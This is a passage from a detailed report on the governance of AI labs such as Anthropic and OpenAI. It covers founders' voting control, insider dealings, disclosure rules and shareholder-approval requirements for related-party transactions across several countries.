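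The employees act through their Class E shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that these shares carry tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. An employee who joins a competitor loses them, according to Rijo.

Requiring the staff's agreement does limit the founders' power, because many employees presumably chose Anthropic for its mission and might refuse to help abolish the body that protects it. But these employees work for the founders, and most own stock that could lose value if the trust blocked a profitable product. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive against directors who had no financial interest. If Anthropic's trustees ever dismissed its leaders, the people voting on whether to overrule the trustees could be in much the same position.

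Anthropic says it planned for the end of Class T in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Some flexibility is reasonable, since nobody has tried this design before and a trust that could never be changed might do harm if its members became negligent or hostile. KSL reports that even if a person with no commitment to the mission gained control of the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is weak, because that person could choose directors who read those provisions loosely.

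Under Anthropic's plan for the end of Class F, the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all the directors they elect at one meeting. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder, but they also make a bad director harder to remove. Large American companies have mostly abandoned them.

### Proxies from two charities

A proxy lets one person vote shares that another person owns. According to Rijo, two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei their votes through irrevocable proxies, so the charities cannot simply take the votes back.

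The charities keep the money their shares earn, and neither has publicly complained. One plausible reason for such an arrangement is that a company may want to be sure that stock given to charity won't be used to support a hostile shareholder. The proxies also change little while Class F decides general votes by itself.

The proxies could become important later. Once Class F lapses, Class A shares decide those votes, and a person who still held proxies over the charities' shares would have more influence than his own holdings gave him. The founders' pledges cover stock worth about 8% of the company. If every recipient gave Amodei a similar proxy, he would control the votes of that 8% without owning any of it. Nobody has reported a plan to do this, but future gifts of Anthropic stock would be worth checking for such terms.

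### Evidence on founder control

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, examined American companies whose insiders held extra votes. As the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake widened, outside shareholders valued each dollar of the company's cash less, apparently because they expected insiders to waste some of it. Chief executives were also paid more, acquisitions were more likely to reduce shareholders' wealth, and capital spending added less value.

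These results are a warning for Anthropic, whose founders plan to give away equity but keep their votes. Cash is a particular concern because the company has just raised so much of it. However, insiders in the study generally controlled their boards, while Anthropic's founders elect only three of the seven directors. The study also measured harm to shareholders, so a lab that turned down profitable business for safety reasons would look wasteful by this standard even if it was doing what its charter promised.

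Stock market returns are more favorable to founders. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures for technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

The two findings can both be true. Founders of the most promising companies have the bargaining power to demand extra votes, so these companies might have done well anyway. Investors may also have paid less for shares that came with weak rights, which would raise their later returns. Ritter's figures make it hard to argue that founder control usually ruins investors, but they don't show that it helps them. The size of the wedge is more informative about tunneling, and it is unusually large at Anthropic.

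### xAI

A public benefit commitment can mean little when no separate body has the power to defend it, as Elon Musk's xAI shows. Musk set up the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a PBC. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. xAI had no known counterpart to the Foundation or the trust that could have objected.

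In March 2025 xAI merged with X, the social network that Musk also controlled. The share exchange valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Musk argued that their futures were "intertwined" and that combining their data, computing and staff made sense. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired the merged business in February 2026.

When one person controls both sides of a merger, the exchange ratio determines which company's other owners gain. At the announced values, xAI's shareholders received about 71% of the merged company. If X had been worth only $20 billion, the total would have been $100 billion. xAI's shareholders would then have exchanged a company worth $80 billion for a stake worth about $71 billion, and the owners of X would have gained the $9 billion difference. This is only an illustration, since no court has found either price unfair and many investors owned shares in both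 companies.

### Foundations that have kept control

In Denmark, charities have controlled large companies for generations, often by owning enough votes to choose the board. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that such companies borrowed less than others, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. This is evidence that a charity need not eventually lose control to managers or investors. But low turnover among managers could reflect patience or weak supervision, and long survival does not prove that a company served a public purpose.

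The Novo Nordisk Foundation, one of these foundations, recently used its power over the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. It holds about 28% of the company's capital and 77% of its votes through a holding company. In October 2025, after disagreeing with the Foundation over the makeup of the board, the company's chair and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. The Foundation's own chair took over the company's board the following month. There was no staff revolt like the one that reversed the OpenAI board's decision.

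The difference is probably due partly to the type of business. If its scientists resign, a drugmaker still has its patents and factories, while an AI lab can lose much of its future value in a week. Danish foundations also operate under a law written for them, and a public authority supervises them and must approve changes to their charters.

Board overlap seems to matter in Denmark too. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies performed better when their leadership was more distant from the foundation's. More successful companies may find it easier to support a separate foundation board, so this doesn't prove that separation improves performance. But the finding gives OpenAI a reason to have more separate directors than the two that California and Delaware required.

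## Disclosure rules and what they have achieved

Nobody can challenge a deal without knowing it exists. Under American law, charities and listed companies must publish many of their dealings with insiders, but private companies can keep most of theirs secret. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, and OpenAI Group is still private, so outsiders can learn very different things about each.

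### What a charity must report

A large charity files a public Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service every year. On Schedule L, it reports its dealings with "interested persons". These include its directors, senior staff, founders and largest donors, their families, and any company in which such people together hold more than 35%. The charity generally has to report business payments to one of them once they exceed $100,000 in a year. On Schedule R, it lists the organizations it controls and most of its dealings with them above $50,000, and explains how it calculated the amounts.

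These schedules would show rent the Foundation paid to one of its directors. They generally wouldn't show a power contract between OpenAI Group and Helion, because Schedule L covers business the charity itself does. Even if the Foundation had signed the contract, Sam Altman's stake of roughly 31% in Helion would fall below the 35% ownership threshold unless other interested persons owned enough of Helion to bring the total above it.

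The returns also arrive late. A charity whose year ends in December must file by mid-May of the following year but can get a six-month extension. The public might therefore not learn about a payment the charity made in January 2026 until November 2027.

### What a listed company must report

A company that sells shares to the public must follow Regulation S-K, a set of disclosure rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 404 requires it to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons are the company's directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of any class of its voting stock, and the immediate family members of any of these people. The company must name the person and give the approximate value of both the transaction and the person's interest in it. It must also describe its policy for reviewing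 such transactions and identify any it did not review.

The low, fixed threshold matters because most other disclosure depends on what is material to the company, and a very large company can spend billions on a contract that isn't material. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, which runs computer networks. The payments equal about 39% of Akamai's annual revenue, so Akamai disclosed the agreement, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. An executive who owned part of such a supplier could profit greatly from a contract that the lab considered too small to discuss. Item 404 is meant to require disclosure of that contract however large the lab becomes.

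Item 404 generally doesn't require disclosure of an insider's interest that consists only of a seat on the other company's board, a stake of less than 10%, or both. Altman's 7.6% stake in Reddit, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, would probably have been exempt even if OpenAI had been listed.

The rule can also fail to cover investors whose shares carry no votes. Zinner reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the share sale, before counting the underwriters' extra shares. Both hold nonvoting Class N stock, as do the seven companies that bought $26 billion of shares privately alongside the public offering. Five of those seven already supply Anthropic with chips or computing. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic's largest business relationships therefore fall outside the related-party sections of the prospectus.

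Anthropic described the contracts elsewhere in the document, so this didn't keep them secret. But a review policy that covers only "related persons" would not automatically apply to a new deal with Amazon. Because the suppliers' stock is nonvoting, they can't choose Anthropic's directors, but they also fall outside a rule designed for powerful shareholders.

The American accounting standard on related parties is broader, covering owners of more than 10% of the votes and anyone with enough influence over one side of a deal to keep it from fully pursuing its own interests. The notes to the accounts must describe the relationship and give the amounts. A company may state there that a deal was on arm's-length terms only if it can substantiate the claim.

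The table applies these rules to five relationships, on the assumption that OpenAI Group were a listed company.

| Relationship | Charity's tax return | Item 404 | Notes to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group and Helion (Altman owns about 31%) | Generally no | Yes | Probably, if the amounts are material |
| OpenAI Group and Reddit (Altman owned 7.6%) | Generally no | Probably not | Probably not |
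| OpenAI Group and Microsoft | No | Yes, if Microsoft holds over 5% of a voting class | Probably |
| OpenAI Group and the Foundation | Yes, on Schedule R | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic and Amazon | No charity is involved | Not while Amazon's shares carry no votes | Only if Amazon has significant influence over Anthropic |

### What a private company need not publish

OpenAI Group is not listed, so Item 404 does not apply to it. A private company may prepare accounts that follow the accounting standard, but it may choose to show them only to its investors and lenders. Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) adds little to what the company must disclose. Delaware requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but the company does not have to publish the statement, its accounts, its contracts or a list of its owners.

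While Anthropic was private, outsiders learned about its finances largely from other organizations' documents. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon did not disclose the size of its stake in Anthropic, so analysts had to estimate it from Amazon's accounts. Google's stake had come out in court documents. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that SpaceX, not Anthropic, revealed that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for a data center in Memphis. Cape Fear Advisors traced another deal, reported at $6.8 billion, to a press release from the computing company CoreWeave, which had not mentioned the deal in its SEC filings.

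Piecing together information this way depends on the other party being a listed company or choosing to disclose details. Helion and OpenAI Group are both private, so neither has to publish a contract between them.

### Draft filings and blacked-out contracts

A company that plans to list its shares can first send the SEC a confidential draft. SEC staff comment on the draft, and the company revises it. The company must publish the registration statement and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares. If it drops the plan, it never has to publish them.

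Anthropic announced its draft registration statement on June 1 without giving the number of shares or the price (Anthropic 2026). It published the registration statement on October 26, and the SEC declared it effective on November 18 (Anthropic 2026). Investors had just over three weeks to study a long prospectus and 33 exhibits. Zinner found that the totals in the first public version's table of contractual commitments were blank. In the final prospectus, they came to roughly $900 billion.

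Reuters had seen a copy of the prospectus sooner, and on October 6 *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave details of Amodei's pay based on that copy.

Companies must attach their important contracts to a registration statement, but Item 601(b)(10)(iv) lets them black out terms that are both confidential and immaterial. Rijo found this provision cited throughout Anthropic's exhibits. Since 2019, companies have been able to make these redactions without asking the SEC first, although its staff can demand a complete copy and an explanation.

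The company therefore makes the first judgment about what investors need to know. One percent of Anthropic's $161.2 billion lease commitment to Broadcom is about $1.6 billion. That amount might be immaterial to a company of Anthropic's size, but it would be a large loss for a charity or an individual.

The rules are stricter for insiders: a company generally has to file even an ordinary business contract with one of its directors or officers, unless the contract is immaterial. That makes the apparent absence of an executive's company from Anthropic's exhibits somewhat better evidence than it would otherwise be. But the requirement concerns contracts with the insiders themselves, so it may not cover a contract with a supplier that an insider partly owns.

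### A hypothetical deal in 72 countries

The best-known comparison of these rules is a 2008 study by Simeon Djankov, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer. They asked lawyers about an imaginary businessman, Mr. James, who owns 60% of a company called Buyer and 90% of another, Seller. James proposes that Buyer purchase trucks that Seller no longer needs, at a price equal to 10% of Buyer's assets. Buyer's other shareholders later complain that it paid too much.

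If Buyer overpays by $2 million, James loses $1.2 million as a shareholder of Buyer and gains $1.8 million as a shareholder of Seller, so he is $600,000 better off. Buyer's other shareholders lose $800,000.

James obeys every rule on disclosure and approval, so the study measures how hard it is for a controller to enrich himself legally and how easily the other shareholders could stop him or recover their money. *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working-paper version, explains that the lawyers described the minimum legal requirements in force in May 2003. Lawyers from 102 countries gave complete answers, and the final sample covers the 72 where they also confirmed the data.

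Djankov and his co-authors turned the answers into an index from 0 to 1 with four equally weighted parts. The two that cover protection before the deal are whether disinterested shareholders must approve it and what Buyer and James must reveal, including whether an independent party reviews the terms. The two that cover protection afterward are what Buyer must reveal in its regular reports and how easily shareholders can prove wrongdoing in court, which depends on who may sue, what they must prove and what evidence they can get. A country with perfect disclosure but no shareholder vote and no workable lawsuits would score 0.5.

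Countries with higher scores had larger stock markets relative to their economies. Scores were much higher in common-law countries such as Britain, which ranked fifth, than in civil-law countries such as Italy, which ranked 42nd. The results supported requiring full disclosure and approval by disinterested shareholders for large deals. Ongoing disclosure also seemed to help where shareholders could sue fairly easily. Fines and prison terms for deals that had met the disclosure and approval requirements did not seem to help, but Djankov and his co-authors caution that this result does not apply to concealed deals.

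These correlations are weak evidence that disclosure reduces tunneling. Causation may run the other way, since a country where millions of people own shares has many voters who want strict rules. Countries with good disclosure rules may also have better courts, newspapers and tax inspectors. Dyck and Zingales faced the same problem when they compared the price of control across countries. Common law doesn't settle the question either, because a country's legal tradition can affect its markets in many ways besides its rules on self-dealing.

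The size of a stock market is also an indirect outcome, since it may reflect investors' confidence but does not measure how much money insiders took. The index combines disclosure with votes and lawsuits, so a high score cannot show what disclosure would achieve by itself.

### What happened when disclosure rules changed

A change in the rules gives better evidence, because researchers can compare affected organizations with similar unaffected ones. In 1964 Congress extended the disclosure requirements for companies on American stock exchanges to large companies whose shares traded elsewhere. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) found that the shares of the most affected companies outperformed those of unaffected listed companies by 11.5% to 22.1% from the proposal of the law until it took effect.

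Investors evidently expected to benefit. Greenstone and his co-authors could not tell how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders, and better-informed investors might have valued the companies more highly for other reasons. The law also extended rules on shareholder voting and insiders' trading, so even this was not a test of disclosure alone.

Charities, like city governments, have no shareholders who can respond to bad news by selling. *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (Mas, 2017) examined a 2010 mandate that California cities post their employees' salaries online. Top managers' pay fell by about 7% compared with cities that already published salaries, and managers became 75% more likely to quit. Publicity therefore changed behavior without any threat from investors. But the cuts were no larger where pay had been out of line with measures of what the job should be worth,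 and Mas concluded that the public's dislike of high pay explained them better than improved accountability did. Disclosure that drives away good managers along with overpaid ones could leave a charity worse off.

There is less evidence about charities. In 2008 the Internal Revenue Service added a question to Form 990 about significant diversions of assets, such as theft. By 2013 The Washington Post had found more than 1,000 organizations that had answered yes. The answers revealed many losses, but nobody had collected comparable data before 2008, so the total can't show whether the reporting requirement reduced diversions.

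Illinois nursing homes are a clearer case of disclosure failing to stop a practice. The homes that Gandhi and Olenski studied had to tell the state what they paid related companies, yet they still hid most of their profits in those payments. The reports were detailed, but finding the markup in them took sophisticated statistical work that few families or officials were likely to do.

Disclosure is therefore more likely to work when the information is easy to interpret and its readers can act on it. A manager's salary is a single number that a newspaper can print. Computing contracts, like the nursing homes' rents, are harder to interpret because a reader needs to know what a fair price would have been.

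### What Anthropic's filing added

The registration statement disclosed much that had been private, including the trust agreement, the founders' agreement and the proxies that two charities had given Dario Amodei. Some of it changes how Anthropic's earlier statements should be read. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, reports that the co-founders' promises to give away 80% of their stakes are not legally binding. The founders may well honor these promises, but one who changed his mind could keep both the money and his part of the group's voting power.

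The filing also let outsiders value those stakes. Before the company listed, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated each co-founder's fortune from the number of shares they owned.

Anthropic's figures on executive benefits are far more precise than anything OpenAI has published about its own executives. In 2025 Anthropic spent $2,745,874 on Dario Amodei's personal security, more than four times his salary of $654,167, and $97,055 on his personal travel by private jet. It spent another $1,293,629 on security and transport for his sister Daniela, the company's president. Dario's total pay was just under $18 million, most of it in stock and options.

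There is little sign that insiders are taking value through these benefits, as sometimes happens. A security firm had studied the risks to both of them, and the board found "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns". Dina also reports that a Claude user claimed to have Amodei "in his sights", and that a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Readers can now disagree with the board about the amount, which was impossible a year earlier.

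The sums are tiny beside Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers, for which the crucial prices remain hidden.

### What the public knows about OpenAI

OpenAI has published much less, because only its charity has had to file. The list of Altman's holdings came from Musk's lawsuit. Altman proposed working with Helion in late 2022, and the court document that valued his stake appeared in May 2026, about three and a half years later. If OpenAI had been a listed company, Item 404 would probably have required it to describe any Helion agreement and Altman's interest in it within about 16 months. A lawsuit can reveal more than a routine filing, because lawyers can question executives under oath, but it requires someone with a reason to sue and enough money to do so.

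OpenAI's confidential draft from June 2026 could have filled many of the gaps. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reported in September that Altman had put the listing on hold to prioritize AI safety and alignment. The delay may be good for the mission, since public shareholders could press a lab to release products sooner, but it also lets the draft stay confidential, apart from the figures The Information obtained.

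According to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026), ten state attorneys general wrote to the SEC's chair in May 2026 to ask for closer scrutiny of Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's stock once the stock was added to the pooled funds they invest in, and that conflicts of interest and executives' transactions should be in the public record. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law's request for comment.

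The SEC may be moving in the opposite direction. Bracy objects that it has proposed lighter disclosure for companies with higher valuations, and her coalition asked it to make OpenAI disclose all its governance risks. The argument for lighter rules is presumably that more companies would list if listing were cheaper, and that even under those rules a listed company publishes more than a private one. But for a lab with many insider dealings, compliance costs little compared with the sums involved.

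OpenAI could voluntarily publish its conflict-of-interest policy and an annual list of deals with its leaders' companies, even while its shares remain unlisted.

### The case for keeping prices secret

Labs have good reasons to withhold some terms, including bargaining with suppliers. A rival lab could also use delivery dates and quantities to work out when Anthropic would have enough computing power to train its next model.

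Publishing prices can even raise them. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual suppliers' prices for ready-mixed concrete to encourage competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that prices rose by 15–20% within a year. They attributed the rise to weaker competition, because suppliers could now see whether their rivals were giving discounts. AI computing also has only a few large suppliers, although chips vary more than concrete does and their prices go out of date quickly.

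This argument supports hiding the price of a chip. It gives much less reason to hide that a director owns part of the supplier, how large the stake is or how much the lab paid in total, because competitors would learn little from these facts. Item 404 makes roughly this distinction. A listed company can redact unit prices from a contract but must still report the value of an insider's interest in it. Someone other than the insider still has to see the price, even if it is redacted.

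## Approval by people with no stake in the deal

Disclosure lets outsiders object to an insider's deal, but the people who made the deal still decide whether it goes ahead. Many legal systems therefore also require someone with no personal interest in the deal to approve it first. The table lists the usual requirements from mildest to strictest.

| Requirement | Who decides | Common way around it |
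|---|---|---|
| Recusal | The remaining directors or managers | Propose the deal, or limit the alternatives, before withdrawing |
| Approval by independent directors | Directors with no interest in the deal, often on a committee | Put friendly directors on the committee |
| Majority-of-the-minority vote | Shareholders with no interest in the deal | Split the deal to stay below the threshold, or mislead the voters |
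| Outright ban | Nobody | Use a third party, or a legal form that the ban does not cover |

### How insiders get around the requirements

Recusal usually covers only the final decision. Suppose a lab needs ten million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, and its chief executive owns 31% of a power company. He shows the board an offer from his company at $60 per megawatt-hour and one from another supplier at $75, and then leaves the room. The other directors sensibly choose his company. If he left out a third supplier that would have charged $50, the lab overpays by $100 million a year, and his share of that is $31 million.

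Sam Altman recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, but he had already proposed the company to the board and vouched for it, so he could still have influenced the choice of supplier. Nothing shows that he concealed a better one. Recusal would protect a lab more if it began when someone first suggested the deal, and if a person who did not report to the chief executive chose which alternatives to consider.

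Requiring approval by independent directors is stricter because it excludes anyone with close ties to the insider, as well as the insider himself. But an insider may be able to influence who reviews the deal. Suppose each of nine directors has a one-in-five chance of being willing to favor the chief executive. The chance that a majority would favor him is about 2%. If he needs only a committee of two and can choose its members, the chance that he can find two willing directors is about 56%. Real directors influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

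The complaint in *Dodiya v. Franklin*, a recent Delaware case, alleges that recusal, a committee and a shareholder vote all failed as safeguards in the same deal. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026) describes the allegations. In 2023 an investment vehicle bid for Whole Earth Brands, whose chief executive was the son of the man who controlled the bidder. The chief executive had sent his family's investment firm an internal analysis valuing the company at $9.73 a share when the market price was $3.84. He later recused himself but refused to promise not to share confidential information. The board still sent him papers from the committee reviewing the bid and let him attend a meeting about it.

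One of the committee's three members was the company's executive chairman, who had served for 14 years on the board of one of the father's companies. The chairman obtained a $1.4 million consulting agreement on the day the board approved the sale. The company told shareholders that the chief executive had received no information about the process after his recusal. 81% of eligible shareholders voted for the sale at $4.875 a share.

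In August 2026 the court let the claims against the chief executive and the executive chairman proceed. It has not decided whether the allegations are true, and the internal analysis doesn't prove that the shares were worth $9.73. The price was also 56% above the shares' trading price before the bid. Still, a vote offers little protection if the company misinforms the voters.

Shareholders cannot vote on every small contract, so minority votes also need a size threshold, which an insider can avoid by splitting a large deal into several small ones. India makes this harder by adding up a company's expected deals with each related party over the financial year. Under an earlier version of the rule, shareholders had to vote if the total would exceed 10% of the company's revenue (Jain, He and Sunder, *Disclosure and Shareholder Voting*). With only that threshold, a lab with $30 billion in annual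 revenue could buy almost $3 billion of services a year from a director's company without a vote, and more if the director owned several companies. India has since added a fixed limit in rupees, so its largest companies must now put smaller deals to a vote.

A ban removes the need to judge the price, but it doesn't stop indirect tunneling, in which the lab itself deals only with an outsider. A ban also prevents useful deals. Li (2022), in *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation*, considers the loss from a complete ban too great because companies in the same group can often supply or finance one another when markets work badly. A lab that could not buy computing from its investors would have few other places to buy it. Banning only contracts with companies in which the lab's executives own large stakes would do the lab much less harm.

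### India's vote on related-party deals

India introduced a shareholder vote on related-party deals after the Satyam scandal of 2009, which came to light partly through suspicious transactions of this kind. The Companies Act of 2013 required listed companies to get advance approval for large related-party deals from shareholders unconnected to the related party.

Li examined 348 of these proposals from the first two years. Of these, 34 (9.77%) had more than a quarter of the votes cast against them, compared with only 0.56% of other proposals at the same companies. Shareholders objected more at companies with more related-party dealings and more foreign institutional investors, and less at profitable companies.

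The vote could also discourage insiders from proposing bad deals. Li tested this by comparing companies the rule was likely to affect with companies it was less likely to affect, before and after it took effect. Related-party transactions fell substantially relative to assets at the more affected companies. The remaining deals at those companies also became more closely associated with high profits, which suggests that the rule removed bad deals more often than good ones. Share prices rose when the law passed important legislative stages, so investors apparently expected to benefit.

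The study could not observe how much money insiders took. The vote was also part of a wider revision of company law, which may explain some of the change. Li acknowledges that managers might abandon a valuable but complicated deal because they expect shareholders to misunderstand it, and a fall in the total volume of deals would include those abandoned deals.

Singh and Kumar (2024) also found that India's regulations reduced related-party transactions and raised the share that were beneficial. But the 2018 reforms had a larger effect than those of 2013 and 2015, so the original vote was probably not enough by itself.

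Shareholders may also be poor judges of the deals they vote on. He, Jain and Sunder (2020) found that the tone of a company's description of a deal influenced the votes but did not predict later profits. The problem would be worse if a lab asked shareholders to approve a computing contract, because the lab would probably redact the price.

### Israel's veto over controllers' pay

The effect of most shareholder votes is hard to measure because companies propose deals only when they expect to win. A 2011 reform in Israel avoided this problem by setting a deadline. Before the reform, controlling shareholders and their relatives who worked as executives or directors needed only a third of minority shareholders to approve their pay, and the approval never expired. Afterward, they needed a majority and had to win it again every three years. An executive who missed the deadline could receive no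 more than a small statutory amount.

*The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (Fried, Kamar and Yafeh, 2019) uses data on 554 companies from 2008 to 2015 to study a reform that gave minority shareholders a veto over the pay of controlling executives. It compares these executives' pay with that of other executives, whom the reform did not directly affect. Controlling executives earned 13–17% less than they would have without the reform, or $52,000 to $68,000 a year less on pay of $400,000. The reduction was about 20% among those whose deadline for complying fell in 2011, who had the least time to prepare.

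Of 773 approvals under the new rule, 280 (36%) came with a pay cut, about twice the rate for other kinds of approval. Rami Levy, who controlled a supermarket chain and was its chief executive, had to halve his bonus to win the vote. About 50 controlling executives stayed in their jobs for little or no pay, and outsiders replaced about 30 others. The average fall in pay probably understates the effect because it leaves out people who disappeared from the lists of top earners.

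The reform also covered most of the other deals insiders could have used to replace lost pay. Among 108 large companies with available data, these other related-party transactions fell by slightly more than half relative to assets. Fried and colleagues caution that they could not tell how much value insiders extracted through each deal. They also cite an argument that Israeli courts had become more lenient, in which case insiders might have taken more from fewer deals.

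The study found no significant rise in the value of companies whose controllers had taken pay cuts, which isn't surprising because one person's pay is a small part of most companies' costs. The study also could not establish that the earlier pay was excessive, only that minority shareholders were unwilling to keep approving it.

The evidence from Israel is stronger than that from India because the law, rather than insiders, set the timing of most votes. A lab could apply the same deadline to its contracts with leaders' companies, ending each one after three years unless disinterested people renewed it. But a salary is much easier to judge than a contract for computing or fusion power, so the veto might work less well for those contracts.

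### Evidence from China

China required minority shareholders to approve certain proposals, including sales of new shares. One study found that the rule improved the quality of corporate decisions only at companies where mutual funds owned more of the shares, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016). A fund with a large holding has more reason than a small investor to study a proposal closely. Fried and colleagues note that the study had no comparison group of share sales outside the rule.

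Jin and Wu found that China's rule also had drawbacks. Companies adjusted their investment more slowly when profitability changed, and their shares lost value, apparently because raising money became harder. Difficulty raising money would be a serious problem for an AI lab, which may need billions of dollars quickly. A lab could reduce this problem by requiring a vote only on deals with insiders, not on ordinary fundraising.

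### Delaware relaxes its rules

Delaware, where both labs are organized, has moved in the other direction. Before 2025, if a controlling shareholder's deal with the company gave it a benefit that other shareholders did not receive, a court would generally ask whether the deal was entirely fair. Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025) explains that the controller could avoid this test only by agreeing in advance to both negotiation by an independent committee and a vote of the minority shareholders.

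The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025), usually called SB 21, made approval by either a committee or a minority shareholder vote enough to avoid a fairness review for most deals. Controllers buying out the other shareholders still need both. The committee needs only two disinterested directors, but it must have the power to negotiate and reject the deal. The minority vote requires a majority of the votes cast, so if half the eligible shares vote, just over a quarter of all eligible shares can approve a deal.

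SB 21 also makes it harder to challenge a director's independence. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, a court must presume that the director is disinterested unless the challenger has substantial and specific evidence. In *Dodiya*, the court treated one director as disinterested even though that director had received more than $12 million through a working relationship with the executive chairman that ended in 2014. The law also generally lets shareholders demand only formal records, such as minutes, board papers and independence questionnaires.

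Supporters of SB 21 worried that companies would leave Delaware and take their fees with them, according to Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state when a shareholder challenged the law. Elon Musk had moved Tesla's incorporation to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down his pay package. Supporters can also reasonably argue that a committee can bargain for a better price, while shareholders can only accept or reject the one they are offered. But controllers usually appoint the independent directors, as Fried and colleagues point out, so removing the shareholder vote leaves committee approval, the requirement that a controller can influence more easily.

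The challenge, *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, concerned a $117 million purchase of assets from Clearway's controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The shareholder who sued argued that the law unconstitutionally limited the power of Delaware's Court of Chancery and extinguished existing claims. In February 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the court considered it a legitimate use of legislative power and allowed it to apply retroactively. The court was deciding whether legislators could change the rule, so its decision isn't evidence that the change was wise.

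*Dodiya* is the best evidence so far that the easier route has limits. The court let part of the case proceed because the board had allegedly misinformed shareholders and been recklessly indifferent to leaks, but it dismissed the claims against the five outside directors. One lawsuit can't show whether insiders are getting better terms than they did before 2025.

### What the Delaware law means for the labs

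SB 21 treats anyone who can choose a majority of a company's directors as a controlling stockholder, even if they own few or no ordinary shares. That definition covers the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Anthropic founders' company, which holds 50.1% of the general vote, may qualify too.

The definition of a controller does not cover most of the investors who sell computing to the labs. A shareholder who cannot choose most of the board counts as a controller only if it holds at least a third of the votes and has managerial authority. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI Group after the recapitalization, and Amazon and Google hold nonvoting stock in Anthropic. The rules for controllers therefore require no special approval of these investors' contracts, however large.

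Contracts with companies that executives partly own fall under a separate part of SB 21. An executive is protected if disinterested directors approve the deal in good faith, without gross negligence and with knowledge of the important facts. The protection applies even if the executive proposed or negotiated the deal, as long as those directors know it. An arrangement like OpenAI's with Reddit, in which Altman joined the negotiations and the board approved the final terms, could qualify. Delaware law therefore addresses agenda-setting through disclosure to the board and doesn't require an executive to withdraw early.

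However, SB 21 still allows challenges to deals that violate a company's own charter or an agreement with a government authority. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general appears to be such an agreement. If a future version of the memorandum required independent approval of insiders' contracts, SB 21 would not override that requirement.

### Britain drops its mandatory vote

Britain's listing rules used to require a vote of independent shareholders on a related-party deal worth 5% or more of the company by any of several measures. In July 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, abolished that vote for most commercial companies. The company's unconflicted directors must now approve such a deal, and its sponsor, a financial adviser approved by the regulator, must state that it considers the terms fair and reasonable. The company must also announce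 the deal.

The regulator wanted to attract more companies to London, where the number of listed companies had fallen by about 40% since 2008. It thought votes added cost and delay, and it openly accepted that the new rules would expose investors to more risk. The British approach is stricter than Delaware's in one respect, because it requires an independent opinion and Delaware's committee can approve a deal without one. But the company pays the sponsor that gives this opinion, and the sponsor may hope for more business.

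Interest rates and share prices have also affected London's listings since 2024, so a change in the number of listings cannot show whether the votes had kept companies away. Any cost to shareholders would take longer to appear, because a contract may reduce profits for years before anyone realizes it is bad.

### The rules for charities

American charities have their own rules on deals with insiders.

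| Rules | What they require | Do they cover the OpenAI Foundation? |
|---|---|---|
| California's self-dealing statute | Fair terms, approval by the other directors and a search for a better deal | Not directly, because it is a Delaware corporation |
| Federal excess-benefit rules | The charity must not give an insider more than it gets back | Yes |
| Federal private-foundation rules | No deals with insiders, with few exceptions | No, because it is a public charity |

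Section 5233 of California's Corporations Code applies when a charity makes a deal in which one of its directors has a material financial interest. The charity must enter the deal for its own benefit and on fair terms. A majority of the directors in office must know about the interest and approve the deal in advance, without counting the interested director's vote. They must also reasonably conclude, after investigating, that the charity could not have found a better arrangement. This last condition addresses the problem of the missing $50 power supplier. The attorney general or a court can approve the deal instead.

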